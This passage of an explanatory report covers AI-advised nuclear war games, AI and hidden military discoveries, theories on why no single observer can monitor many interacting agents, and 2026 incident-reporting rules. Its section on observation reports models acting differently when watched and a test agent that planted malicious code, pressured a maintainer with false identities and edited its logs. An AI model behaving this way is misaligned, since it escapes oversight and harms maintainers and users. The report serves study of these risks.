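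The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5–15% chance of an "accident" that made them more severe, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident. A critical post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents never made an action milder. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes it described as strictly limited to military targets. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

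### One adviser, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues avoided these rules by asking eight models for single decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising. They gave each prompt to each model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. Real differences in the two countries' military doctrines may explain some of this gap.

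The rate of less than 2% is a share of answers and Payne's 95% is a share of games, so they are not directly comparable. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Payne's scoring rules, deadlines and live opponents could account for the rest of the gap. A model that seems safe when it answers one question may therefore be much less safe over a long crisis.

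The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and for DeepSeek's model the figure was 42%. An armed force that relied on such a model might not even know its own reaction rate.

Small changes in wording or language can also change the models' answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a fixed history of nine rounds of conflict and asked for one final decision, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland and recorded about 108,000 actions, found that emphasising norms greatly reduced escalation.

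These experiments leave out much of a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and the options they offered did not include consulting allies or asking for more information. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide data about the models but very little about wars run by people. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

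Their objection is a good reason not to treat Payne's percentages as the odds of nuclear war. It matters less in deciding whether armed forces should take advice from such models, because a tendency learned from one-sided texts would still affect the advice. The best evidence for that decision would come from testing the complete systems that armed forces use, including their instructions, data and human operators.

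### Discoveries with little outward sign

AI may also make it harder for states to know what their rivals are capable of. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior national security figures, examines how AI affects states' ability to understand their environment. A state that knows little about a rival may attack first out of fear or fail to notice a growing threat, but knowing a lot can also be dangerous, because the state may become confident that it can win a war.

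The paper discusses whether AI will make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders can see very little. Military research has traditionally needed many people, large budgets and years of work, which gave rivals some warning. An AI system might find a new way to break codes or detect submarines without any of these signs. The same system might work out a rival's technical secrets from scratch, without spies or stolen documents. Each state could then find it harder both to keep its old secrets and to learn about its rival's new ones.

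Several nuclear powers count on their submarines surviving a first strike because submarines are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would then bring 100 years' worth of progress, while the United States plans to use its new missile submarines until late in the century. A government that merely suspected such a breakthrough might put its forces on higher alert, and its rival could mistake this for preparation to attack.

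Generous, Cook and Pruet argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that a lack of public discoveries should not reassure anyone, because a state would keep a decisive breakthrough secret. They also say that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer might discover, so a government would have to run such an effort itself to find out. Doing so would reduce the government's uncertainty, but a rival that learned of the effort could see it as an arms programme.

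The risk of conflict depends heavily on whether AI's military benefits arrive gradually or suddenly. Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind in AI. If the leader's advantage grows slowly, the weaker state has little reason to start a conflict over it, but if the leader may soon gain a decisive advantage, sabotaging its AI programme now could seem less dangerous than waiting. Even a false belief that a breakthrough is near could therefore cause an attack.

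Experts disagree so widely about AI's future that costly preparations can seem premature. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the resulting inaction "may have created a period of false stability". In Richardson's model, the two contented sides can likewise stay balanced at 5 units each as long as nothing disturbs them, so a quiet period does not show that they are stable.

The paper identifies questions and possible dangers but does not measure how likely those dangers are. None of the people interviewed was confident of predicting the future. The claim about false stability is also hard to test, because false stability would look much like real stability.

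### How AI could calm a crisis

AI could also make war less likely by helping states understand each other. If Richardson was right that much apparent aggression is defensive, a state that understood its rival better would have less reason to react strongly, which would lower *a* or *b*. Pruet and colleagues note that arms-control agreements included transparency measures partly because ignorance can lead to a first strike, and they list improved diplomacy among AI's possible benefits.

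Better warning systems could prevent false alarms like the one in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. A second system can check the first, but it may catch fewer false alarms if both use similar models. Suppose the first system gives one false alarm a year, and the second is independent and wrongly confirms 1% of them. Both would be wrong together about once a century. If similar models led the second to confirm half of them, this would happen about every two years.

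Faster analysis can also give people more time to think. If leaders have ten minutes to respond to a warning and AI cuts the analysis from six minutes to one, they have nine minutes left to decide instead of four. They lose this benefit if they use the extra speed to strike sooner, or if they fear that their rival will.

Payne's games suggest that better understanding alone will not prevent escalation. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway to avoid looking weak. The games rewarded escalation, so a model with different goals might have made better use of the same insight.

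*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* proposes using AI only to restrain escalation. Under a treaty, a third party's system could question or veto a human decision to escalate but could never start or increase an attack. In Richardson's terms, this would raise *m* and *n* without raising *a* and *b*. The difficulty would be assuring each side that the other had not bypassed the system, and that the system would not block a response to a real attack.

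## The argument that no single observer can see the whole

Military secrecy prevents anyone from watching both sides of an arms race. A more general argument holds that no single observer could see the whole of a large population of interacting agents, even if everyone cooperated. It combines ideas from economics, computer science and cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations:

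1. Relevant knowledge is scattered among many people and companies, and much of it is private.
2. What matters is how the agents behave jointly, which separate records do not reveal.
3. A regulator needs as many different responses as the system has disturbances.
4. The agents' decision rules are opaque and keep changing.
5. Agents and their owners behave differently when someone is observing them.
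6. Even someone with complete data may be unable to predict the system without running it.

"Seeing the whole" can mean knowing the system's present state, predicting its future or steering it, and an observer may be able to do one without the others. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but not prevent it, and a thermostat can keep a room warm without a weather forecast. The conclusion can also mean either that an observer who sees the whole is impossible in principle (the strong reading) or only that none exists today (the weak reading).

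### Scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind ever has all the facts on which an economy depends. Many of these facts concern a particular time and place. For example, a shipper may know that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave such facts out because statisticians have to group together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide what someone on the spot should do. Similarly, a count of purchases by AI agents does not include each agent's instructions, its user's bank balance or the message it received a minute earlier.

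Hayek's own work also contains a good objection to worrying that no single observer can see the whole. A system may not need such an observer if it can coordinate itself as a market does. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. The market works "not because any of its members survey the whole field" but because their limited views overlap.

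But prices coordinate people less well when nobody can tell why prices are moving. In the flash crash of 2010, some traders withdrew because they couldn't tell whether the falling prices were faulty data or a real crash. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the annual Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI could make prices harder to interpret. To infer from a price what other traders know, people need to know how those traders turn information into orders, and they may not know this about AI agents.

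AI agents weaken Hayek's premise in one respect. His shipper kept his knowledge in his head, but most of what an AI agent acts on reaches it as text or data that a company can store. These records are scattered mainly because different companies own them. Laws or contracts could bring them together, though users' unstated plans would still be private.

### Patterns across many records

Two agents' logs can each look like coin tosses but form a perfect pattern when combined, as in the parity example. This is a reason to combine logs, but it doesn't show that no single observer can do so. An observer can even measure some joint patterns without the full logs. Kohli's method, for example, measures the correlation among thousands of clients from a single encrypted total.

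An observer with all the logs would still have to decide what to look for, and could miss a pattern that nobody thought to check for. Among 10,000 agents, a computer can compare all of the roughly 50 million pairs, but there are about 167 billion groups of three.

### As many responses as disturbances

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed the law of requisite variety, a limit on how well anyone can control a system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it in this form:

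Variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering

Variety is the number of different possibilities, measured here in bits, so each doubling adds one bit. Buffering is whatever absorbs disturbances without a response, as a thick wall absorbs changes in temperature. Suppose a system faces 64 kinds of disturbance (6 bits), and its regulator has 8 responses (3 bits) and buffering worth 1 bit. At least 2 bits of variety remain (6 − 3 − 1), so the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four.

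A regulator need not be about as complex as the system, although the law seems to imply that it must. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that the popular version of the law, which ignores buffering, is false. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. One response can also work for several disturbances, though the law assumes that each needs its own. When the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds in 2010, the pause could have helped whether a large seller, false orders or late data had caused the fall.

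Ashby later argued that a good regulator must also be a model of the system it regulates. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) defines the best regulator as one that makes outcomes as predictable as possible. A regulator that sometimes chose response A and sometimes B in the same situation, with different outcomes, would not be the best, because it could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome was already more common. If A and B led to the same outcome, it could drop one without changing the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each situation, and Conant and Ashby call this set of responses a model.

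This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A rule to halt trading after a 7% fall and otherwise do nothing also assigns one response to each situation, but it contains almost no information about the traders. Conant and Ashby accept that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models. They add that the model has to change when the system does, which is a more serious problem for anyone regulating AI agents.

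Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every regulator that can keep itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as information arrives. But the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial, such as the belief that anything could happen.

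Neither theorem shows that a regulator must understand an AI-driven market in detail. Ashby did not think control required complete knowledge. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, his 1956 book of the same name discusses very large systems that people have to regulate without ever fully knowing them.

### Opaque and changing rules

Brunnermeier uses the term *asymmetric understanding* for a situation in which AI agents can model humans but humans cannot interpret the agents' decision rules. By his definition, someone understands a thing well enough to answer a particular question if further correct detail would not change the answer. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists did not explain how it works until 1971. The explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it, so doctors already understood it well enough to prescribe it.

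Understanding is asymmetric if one side can anticipate the other's responses while the other systematically misreads it. Brunnermeier's example is the 2016 match of the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the move's purpose. Understanding is not asymmetric when two AI traders cannot interpret each other, because both are ignorant, or when a program acts erratically, because it understands nothing.

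People cannot treat AI agents like aspirin, because an agent may behave differently after its developer retrains the model or its owner changes the instructions. Engineers can record what happens inside a model, but they often cannot use that record to explain a complex decision. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because its answer is another output that may not describe what caused the decision.

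Even so, people can learn a lot about opaque agents from their behaviour. Ashery and colleagues gave single agents invented histories and discovered why populations of agents came to favour the letter M, without examining the model's internal workings. If millions of agents run on a few models, tests of those models cover much of the population, although testers have to repeat them after every update. Brunnermeier expects AI traders' strategies to be too varied to combine into a simple whole, but the evidence of correlated choices suggests they may be less varied than he assumes.

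It is also unclear how well AI agents understand other market participants. The language models in the Federal Reserve experiment mostly ignored the information in other traders' decisions. Brunnermeier notes that people have local and unwritten knowledge that a model's training data may lack. He presents asymmetric understanding as an extreme scenario worth preparing for, and thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its risks. His definition specifies what a researcher would need to test, but he does not measure how common such asymmetry is.

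### How observation changes behaviour

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a regulator investigates every agent that sells more than 1,000 shares in a minute. Owners could limit their agents to 999. Investigations would then fall to zero, while total selling might hardly change.

The Lucas critique in economics is that patterns in past data can break down when a government bases a policy on them. Suppose share prices have fallen by 10% about once every two years. If the central bank promises to buy shares whenever this happens, traders may take more risk because they expect a rescue, and such falls may become more frequent. Economists usually respond by modelling people's goals, which should be more stable than their habits. Brunnermeier argues that the critique "bites twice" with AI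 agents, because they adapt to new policies faster than people do and economists cannot read the agents' goals from their internal workings.

AI models may also react to signs of observation. Brunnermeier cites 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Meinke and colleagues in which some models behaved differently when they had reason to think someone was testing or monitoring them. Collecting more records also does not help an observer if the agents can edit them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a test, run with safeguards against hacking switched off, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, created false identities to pressure its maintainer, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

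These tests were deliberately constructed, and Brunnermeier cautions that the 2024 experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use. Observation also doesn't always make a measure useless. Sometimes it is meant to change behaviour, as when a speed camera makes drivers slow down. Random inspections are hard to prepare for, and a single owner can do little to distort a measure like Kohli's, because one client among thousands barely affects the total.

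### Prediction without shortcuts

There is no shortcut for finding out what a computationally irreducible system, such as the Game of Life, will do. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proved a stronger limit for the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet as a grid of "spins" that are each 0 or 1 and interact only with their neighbours. The paper constructs grids in which, at the lowest energy, each row represents one step of a computation and determines the next row. The magnetisation, or share of spins that are 1, then depends on what the computation eventually does.

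Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will ever stop. It follows that no general procedure can calculate the magnetisation of every such grid, even with complete knowledge of how the spins interact. The same holds for many other properties of the whole grid, including the average correlation between spins a fixed distance apart.

But the proof applies only to infinite grids, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most scientists consider finite systems computable. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the finite case to NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. Predicting a finite population of agents could therefore be extremely hard but still possible. The proof also concerns whether one method can work for every grid, so it does not show that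 any particular market is unpredictable.

Coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few aggregate quantities instead of the state of every part, can make even an irreducible system partly predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied the 256 possible rules for updating a row of cells, each 0 or 1, when a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. For 240 of these rules, they found a simplified rule that, when run on a simplified starting state, gives the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying the outcome.

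One of these, called rule 146, produces patterns that look random. Suppose an observer divides the cells into groups of three and calls a group full if all its cells are 1. A group will be full three steps later only if it and both neighbouring groups are full now. A block of five full groups therefore shrinks to three, then one, then none, and the observer can predict this without following individual cells.

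A simplified version may also leave out everything of interest. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simplified version that is predictable, but it shows only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) takes their work to mean that prediction may simply depend on finding the right level of description. Nobody yet knows that level for AI agents, and familiar quantities can mislead. In Kohli's simulation, volatility barely changed while the risk of a severe fall more than tripled.

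### What partial measurements can reveal

In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its full internal state from the available measurements. Suppose two funds are selling their holdings of the same stock, and an observer sees only their combined holdings each day. The table compares two ways the funds could divide 100 shares at the start.

| Starting holdings | Daily totals if both funds keep 50% each day | Daily totals if the first keeps 50% and the second keeps 90% |
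|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 100, 50, 25 | 100, 66, 47.4 |
| 20 and 80 | 100, 50, 25 | 100, 82, 69.8 |

If both funds keep half their shares each day, every possible split gives the same totals, so the observer can never recover it, however long the record. If the funds sell at different rates, two readings are enough:

First fund's starting holding = (0.9 × first total − second total) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5)

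With totals of 100 and 66, this is (90 − 66) ÷ 0.4 = 60, which leaves 40 for the second fund. If the rates are equal, the formula fails because it divides by zero.

Small errors matter more when the rates are close. An error of 1 share in the second total makes the estimate wrong by 2.5 shares. If the funds instead kept 89% and 90% of their holdings, the same error would make the estimate wrong by 100 shares, which would make it useless. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) describes measurement noise as a significant practical challenge even when researchers know which parts to measure.

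The calculation also depends on knowing the funds' rules. Suppose the second fund has begun keeping only 80% without the observer knowing. The second total is then 62, and the observer wrongly concludes that the funds started with 70 and 30. On the third day, the total is 40.6 instead of the expected 41.8, a gap that noise could easily hide. If the two rates are different and stay fixed throughout, an observer who does not know them can work out both rates and both holdings from four exact readings, though not which fund is which.

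Seeing part of a system can therefore be enough if the rules are known and fixed, but AI agents' rules are often neither. Copies of one model add another difficulty if they follow the same rule. As with the two funds with equal rates, an observer can easily predict their total but cannot tell from it which copy holds what.

An observer may not need to know the full state of a system. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to decide whether the available measurements determine a chosen quantity, even if they do not determine the full state. With equal rates, a regulator can predict the funds' total selling but cannot tell which fund is about to run out of shares. Montanari and colleagues applied their method to a model epidemic, using data from areas with plenty of testing to infer how many people were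 infected in areas with little. They also used it to detect false measurements in power grids.

### Choosing what to measure

When an observer can measure only some parts of a system, the choice of parts matters as much as the number. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, developed a method for choosing them:

1. Draw an arrow from quantity A to quantity B if B affects how A changes. Watching A over time then provides information about B.
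2. Put quantities in the same group if each can be reached from the other by following arrows.
3. Measure at least one quantity from every group that no arrow enters from outside, because nothing measured elsewhere can provide information about that group.

One of their examples, with 11 chemicals, has three such groups, so an observer needs at least three measurements. In the metabolisms of *E. coli*, yeast and humans, the method selects only about 5–10% of the molecules. These measurements are always necessary but not always sufficient, since two different states may produce identical readings, as with the two equal funds. Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 random chemical systems and found that the chosen measurements were sufficient for every system whose reactions were connected.

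In a market where every agent watches the price and every trade moves it, all the agents belong to one group, so the method sets the minimum at a single measurement. But that minimum doesn't account for noise or for agents that behave identically. The observer also needs an accurate map of which agents affect which others. In the small example in *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability*, a variable that was a good choice to measure no longer is after one link is removed. AI agents make and break such links all the time. *A nonlinear graph-based theory for dynamical network observability* (2018) warns that results from such a map may not hold when the strength of a link depends on the state of the system, as it probably does in a market.

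### Managing without seeing everything

People already manage many systems that nobody can observe completely. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature is still easy to measure and control. Weather forecasters likewise work with the average temperature, pressure and wind over large volumes of air.

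Epidemics are a closer comparison, because people respond to news about them. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and people mix evenly, an outbreak shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune. Health officials can use this threshold without knowing who will infect whom. They have to revise it if people change their behaviour or the virus mutates. They usually have weeks to notice such changes, whereas a company can change the model behind millions of agents in a day.

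Institutions can also combine their members' knowledge to understand what no member understands alone, as the investigators did after the flash crash. Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding and sets two conditions for relying on it. Each part must be understood by at least one member, and institutions must be able to evaluate performance, detect serious failures and impose consequences. AI agents threaten the first condition if nobody understands their decision rules.

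Reliable checks can sometimes make up for a lack of understanding. Brunnermeier mentions mathematical proofs that a computer has verified but no mathematician has absorbed. Mathematicians can trust the result without knowing why it holds. Markets seldom allow such a complete check, but an exchange can verify that an agent stayed within its trading limits without understanding why it traded.

### AI as the observer

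AI could remove one of the main obstacles, the shortage of human attention. By October 2026 about 2.5 million people were using Meta's Muse daily. If each person's agent produced 5,000 words of records a day, the total would be 12.5 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading all the records would take more than 100,000 full-time readers. AI systems could do this reading if someone gave them access. Brunnermeier expects that a regulator with AI could monitor markets faster and on a larger scale than any human examiner could.

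Critics can reply that such an observer would become part of the system and add to its complexity. Owners would try to learn what attracts its attention, and traders would respond to its warnings. Brunnermeier describes a similar "hall of mirrors" in central banking, an idea he takes from Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. A central bank studies market prices to learn about the economy, but those prices reflect what traders think the central bank believes.

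Suppose the true level of danger in a market is 10, but an AI observer publishes an estimate of 20. If the signs it monitors depend 60% on the true level and 40% on its last estimate, its next reading is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, and the one after that is 11.6. If the signs depend 90% on its last estimate, the error fades more slowly. The next reading is 19, and after ten rounds it is still about 13.5. An observer that knew the percentage could correct for it. With 40%, for example, it could calculate the true level from the reading of 14 as (14 − 0.4 × 20) ÷ 0.6 = 10. Brunnermeier worries that a central bank facing AI traders will not know how they respond to it.

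A public forecast can be accurate even though it changes the outcome. Suppose agents would sell 90 shares without a forecast, and half a share fewer for each share forecast. If the observer forecasts 90, they will sell only 45, but if it forecasts 60, they will sell 60 (90 − 30). To find the accurate forecast, the observer has to know how the agents will react, so its success again depends on whether their rules are known and stable.

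The observer could reduce this feedback by keeping its findings private, but then it could not warn anyone. It might also share the agents' blind spots if it ran on a similar model. Several observers built on different models would help somewhat, but when the observers disagreed, officials would have to decide which to believe.

### The old debate about central planning

Economists once had a similar argument about planned economies. Around 1920, Ludwig von Mises argued that a complex society cannot calculate rationally without market prices. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices and adjust them when it saw shortages or surpluses.

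Joseph Schumpeter offered another defence of calculation without markets for labour and materials. He argued that when consumers value finished goods, they also implicitly value whatever goes into making them. Hayek answered that this follows only for a mind that already knows all the relevant facts, including the supply of each material. Assuming such a mind leaves out the problem of how people combine knowledge that none of them has in full.

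AI strengthens Lange's side because it can process far more data than any planning board of his time. But Hayek's main objection was about getting the knowledge to the planner, and faster calculation does not solve that. Monitoring for danger requires much less knowledge than planning. A planner must decide how much tin each factory gets, while a monitor only has to notice when many buyers are about to run short at once. The difference shrinks if the monitor intervenes often, because it then has to know what people would have done without the interventions.

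### Impossible or merely absent

The six premises do not establish the strong reading. Hayek himself wrote that it is "just conceptually possible" for one mind to have all the information and reach the market's solution. The argument that nobody could know a system's present state rests mainly on access to records, privacy and cost. Companies and governments could change who has access to records, though many people would have good reasons to object to one observer having access to everything.

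Even an observer with full access to a system would be limited in predicting it. News and accidents keep entering from outside, and if there is no faster way to work out what the system will do, the observer must simulate it. With copies of the agents and faster computers, a simulation could run ahead of reality, but if simulating one hour of trading takes two hours, the forecast arrives too late. Steering a system may require less knowledge than predicting it. An exchange can stop a fall in prices without having predicted it, as long as the same response works for many different causes.

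The weak reading is a factual claim about who holds which records and who can combine them. It could be true today but not in a few years, or true of financial markets but not of a team of agents that one company controls.

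## What governments and companies can observe in 2026

Different companies make AI models, host them, process agents' payments and deploy agents, and each keeps its own records. Governments receive only extracts from these records, mostly after something has gone wrong. The main exception is finance, where American regulators can combine order records from thousands of competing firms.

### Developers, hosts and payment companies

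A model's developer usually has the most detailed view. When an agent uses GPT, Claude or Gemini, its instructions, the material it reads and its replies normally pass through servers run by the developer or a partner. The developer can search this traffic, although some business contracts bar it from keeping the data. The developer cannot see agents running on models that people have downloaded to their own machines.

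A developer also sees both sides of an encounter only if both agents use its models. If its models run 30% of agents and agents meet at random, it sees both sides of 9% of encounters between two agents (0.3 × 0.3) and all sides of 2.7% of encounters among three. With 80.5% of agents, the largest provider's share of chatbot use in Kohli's data, it would see both sides of about 65% of two-agent encounters. Concentration therefore makes a population of agents easier to observe, but it also makes their errors more alike. Even when a developer has both logs, they belong to different customers, and often nothing in them shows that they describe the same event.

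Developers publish some of what they learn. Anthropic's Economic Index and a 2025 OpenAI study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations sort conversations by task or topic. An economist can learn from these reports that many people ask about investments, but not whether their agents all sold the same share on the same morning.

A cloud provider can notice that thousands of its customers' programs have started contacting one website, usually without reading what they send. A payment company sees less detail but covers agents from every developer. In the restaurant example, it could notice ten thousand deposits and refunds before any developer did. It could not tell whether people or agents had made the bookings unless the agents carried identifiers, and it would see nothing if the restaurants took no deposits.

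### Firms that deploy agents

What a firm can observe depends on who owns the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one firm owns every agent. In the second, firms share a platform under agreed rules but have no direct control over one another's agents. In the third, agents interact on the open internet, where no authority covers everyone.

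An organisation can hold all the relevant records without combining them. In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, was managing 11,389 separate schedules for its modernisation projects (Silverman, 2026, *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*). Because nobody had integrated the schedules, the agency could plan several installations at one site without considering their combined effect on controllers.

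### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The official reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require the form to cover which other AI systems took part.

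The definitions exclude much of what could go wrong between agents. An incident qualifies if it causes death or injury through loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Otherwise it must be an actual catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident involving a frontier model". A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash caused entirely by AI agents would probably not qualify, however large the losses.

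According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the summer's hacking by OpenAI's agents, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

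New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, so the office could compare an AI company's report with problems at a bank. The office can also write rules requiring further information.

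In both states, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, which may never happen if the harm arises from interactions between its model and someone else's. New York's governor acknowledged a related problem when she signed the act. Her memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows developers to describe the limits of their knowledge when they report on a model that an outsider has modified.

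The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering interactions, because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for other harms. The duty applies to each developer separately, so two companies whose agents caused harm together would file separate reports, and only if they recognised the harm.

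Illinois has gone further in checking companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares its law, SB 315, with those of California and New York. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company has misreported its own tests, but would need other companies' records to find a failure caused by interactions between their systems.

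Federal officials can also examine some models before their public release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October analysis. A model at that stage has not yet interacted with the agents it will encounter in use, though testers could simulate some of them. Outsiders cannot find out whether testers do this, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

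### What financial regulators can see

Most financial supervisors learn about AI by asking firms. Canadian regulators found that AI adoption among financial institutions rose from about 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023, and projected 70% by 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Survey results can therefore be out of date by the time regulators publish them, and they are limited to what firms know about their own use of AI.

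In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, proposed indicators for monitoring AI, including firms' dependence on the same suppliers and similarities in how markets move. It also reported that most authorities were at an early stage of this work. These indicators could reveal the conditions for a cascade, such as half of all banks relying on one model, but they would not record the cascade itself.

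Financial supervisors also lack authority over the main AI developers, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in an advisory report for the European Systemic Risk Board. They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features that could worsen systemic risk, and note that existing rules mostly protect individuals and shield firms from legal liability. They propose labels on financial products that use AI, more staff and computing for supervisors, and closer cooperation across borders.

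The Consolidated Audit Trail is the best existing record of interaction. The SEC proposed it soon after the 2010 flash crash and adopted the rule in 2012. It records every order for American shares and options, across all exchanges and brokers, from its origin through any changes to its cancellation or execution. An investigator can use it to put one firm's sale and another firm's response in sequence.

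The Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders in US stocks and options, does not record which AI model, if any, chose a trade. It also omits futures, the market where the 2010 flash crash began, so an investigator would have to add records from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Firms report each day's orders by the next morning, and correcting errors takes several more days. This is much faster than in 2010, but too late to halt a crash that lasts minutes.

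### What outside researchers can see

Researchers outside companies and governments depend mostly on what others publish. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, and an OECD monitor gathers them automatically from the news. Both help reveal patterns across companies. But a journalist first has to learn that AI was involved, and a cascade with no obvious cause may never be recorded. The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues describes individual products, not how they affect each other.

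California exempts AI incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. New York will do the same from 2028. Researchers will not be able to use these summaries to match two companies' accounts of the same event, although the state offices that receive the full reports could.

| Instrument | What it records | Delay |
|---|---|---|
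| California incident reports | Serious harm involving one developer's model | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| New York incident reports, from 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm involving one developer's model | 2 to 15 days |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | One developer's practices | Up to a year |
| Surveys of financial firms | Each firm's use of AI | Months to years |
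| Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders from all firms, in sequence | Next morning, then several days of corrections |
| Public incident databases | Harms that someone has reported publicly | Days to months |

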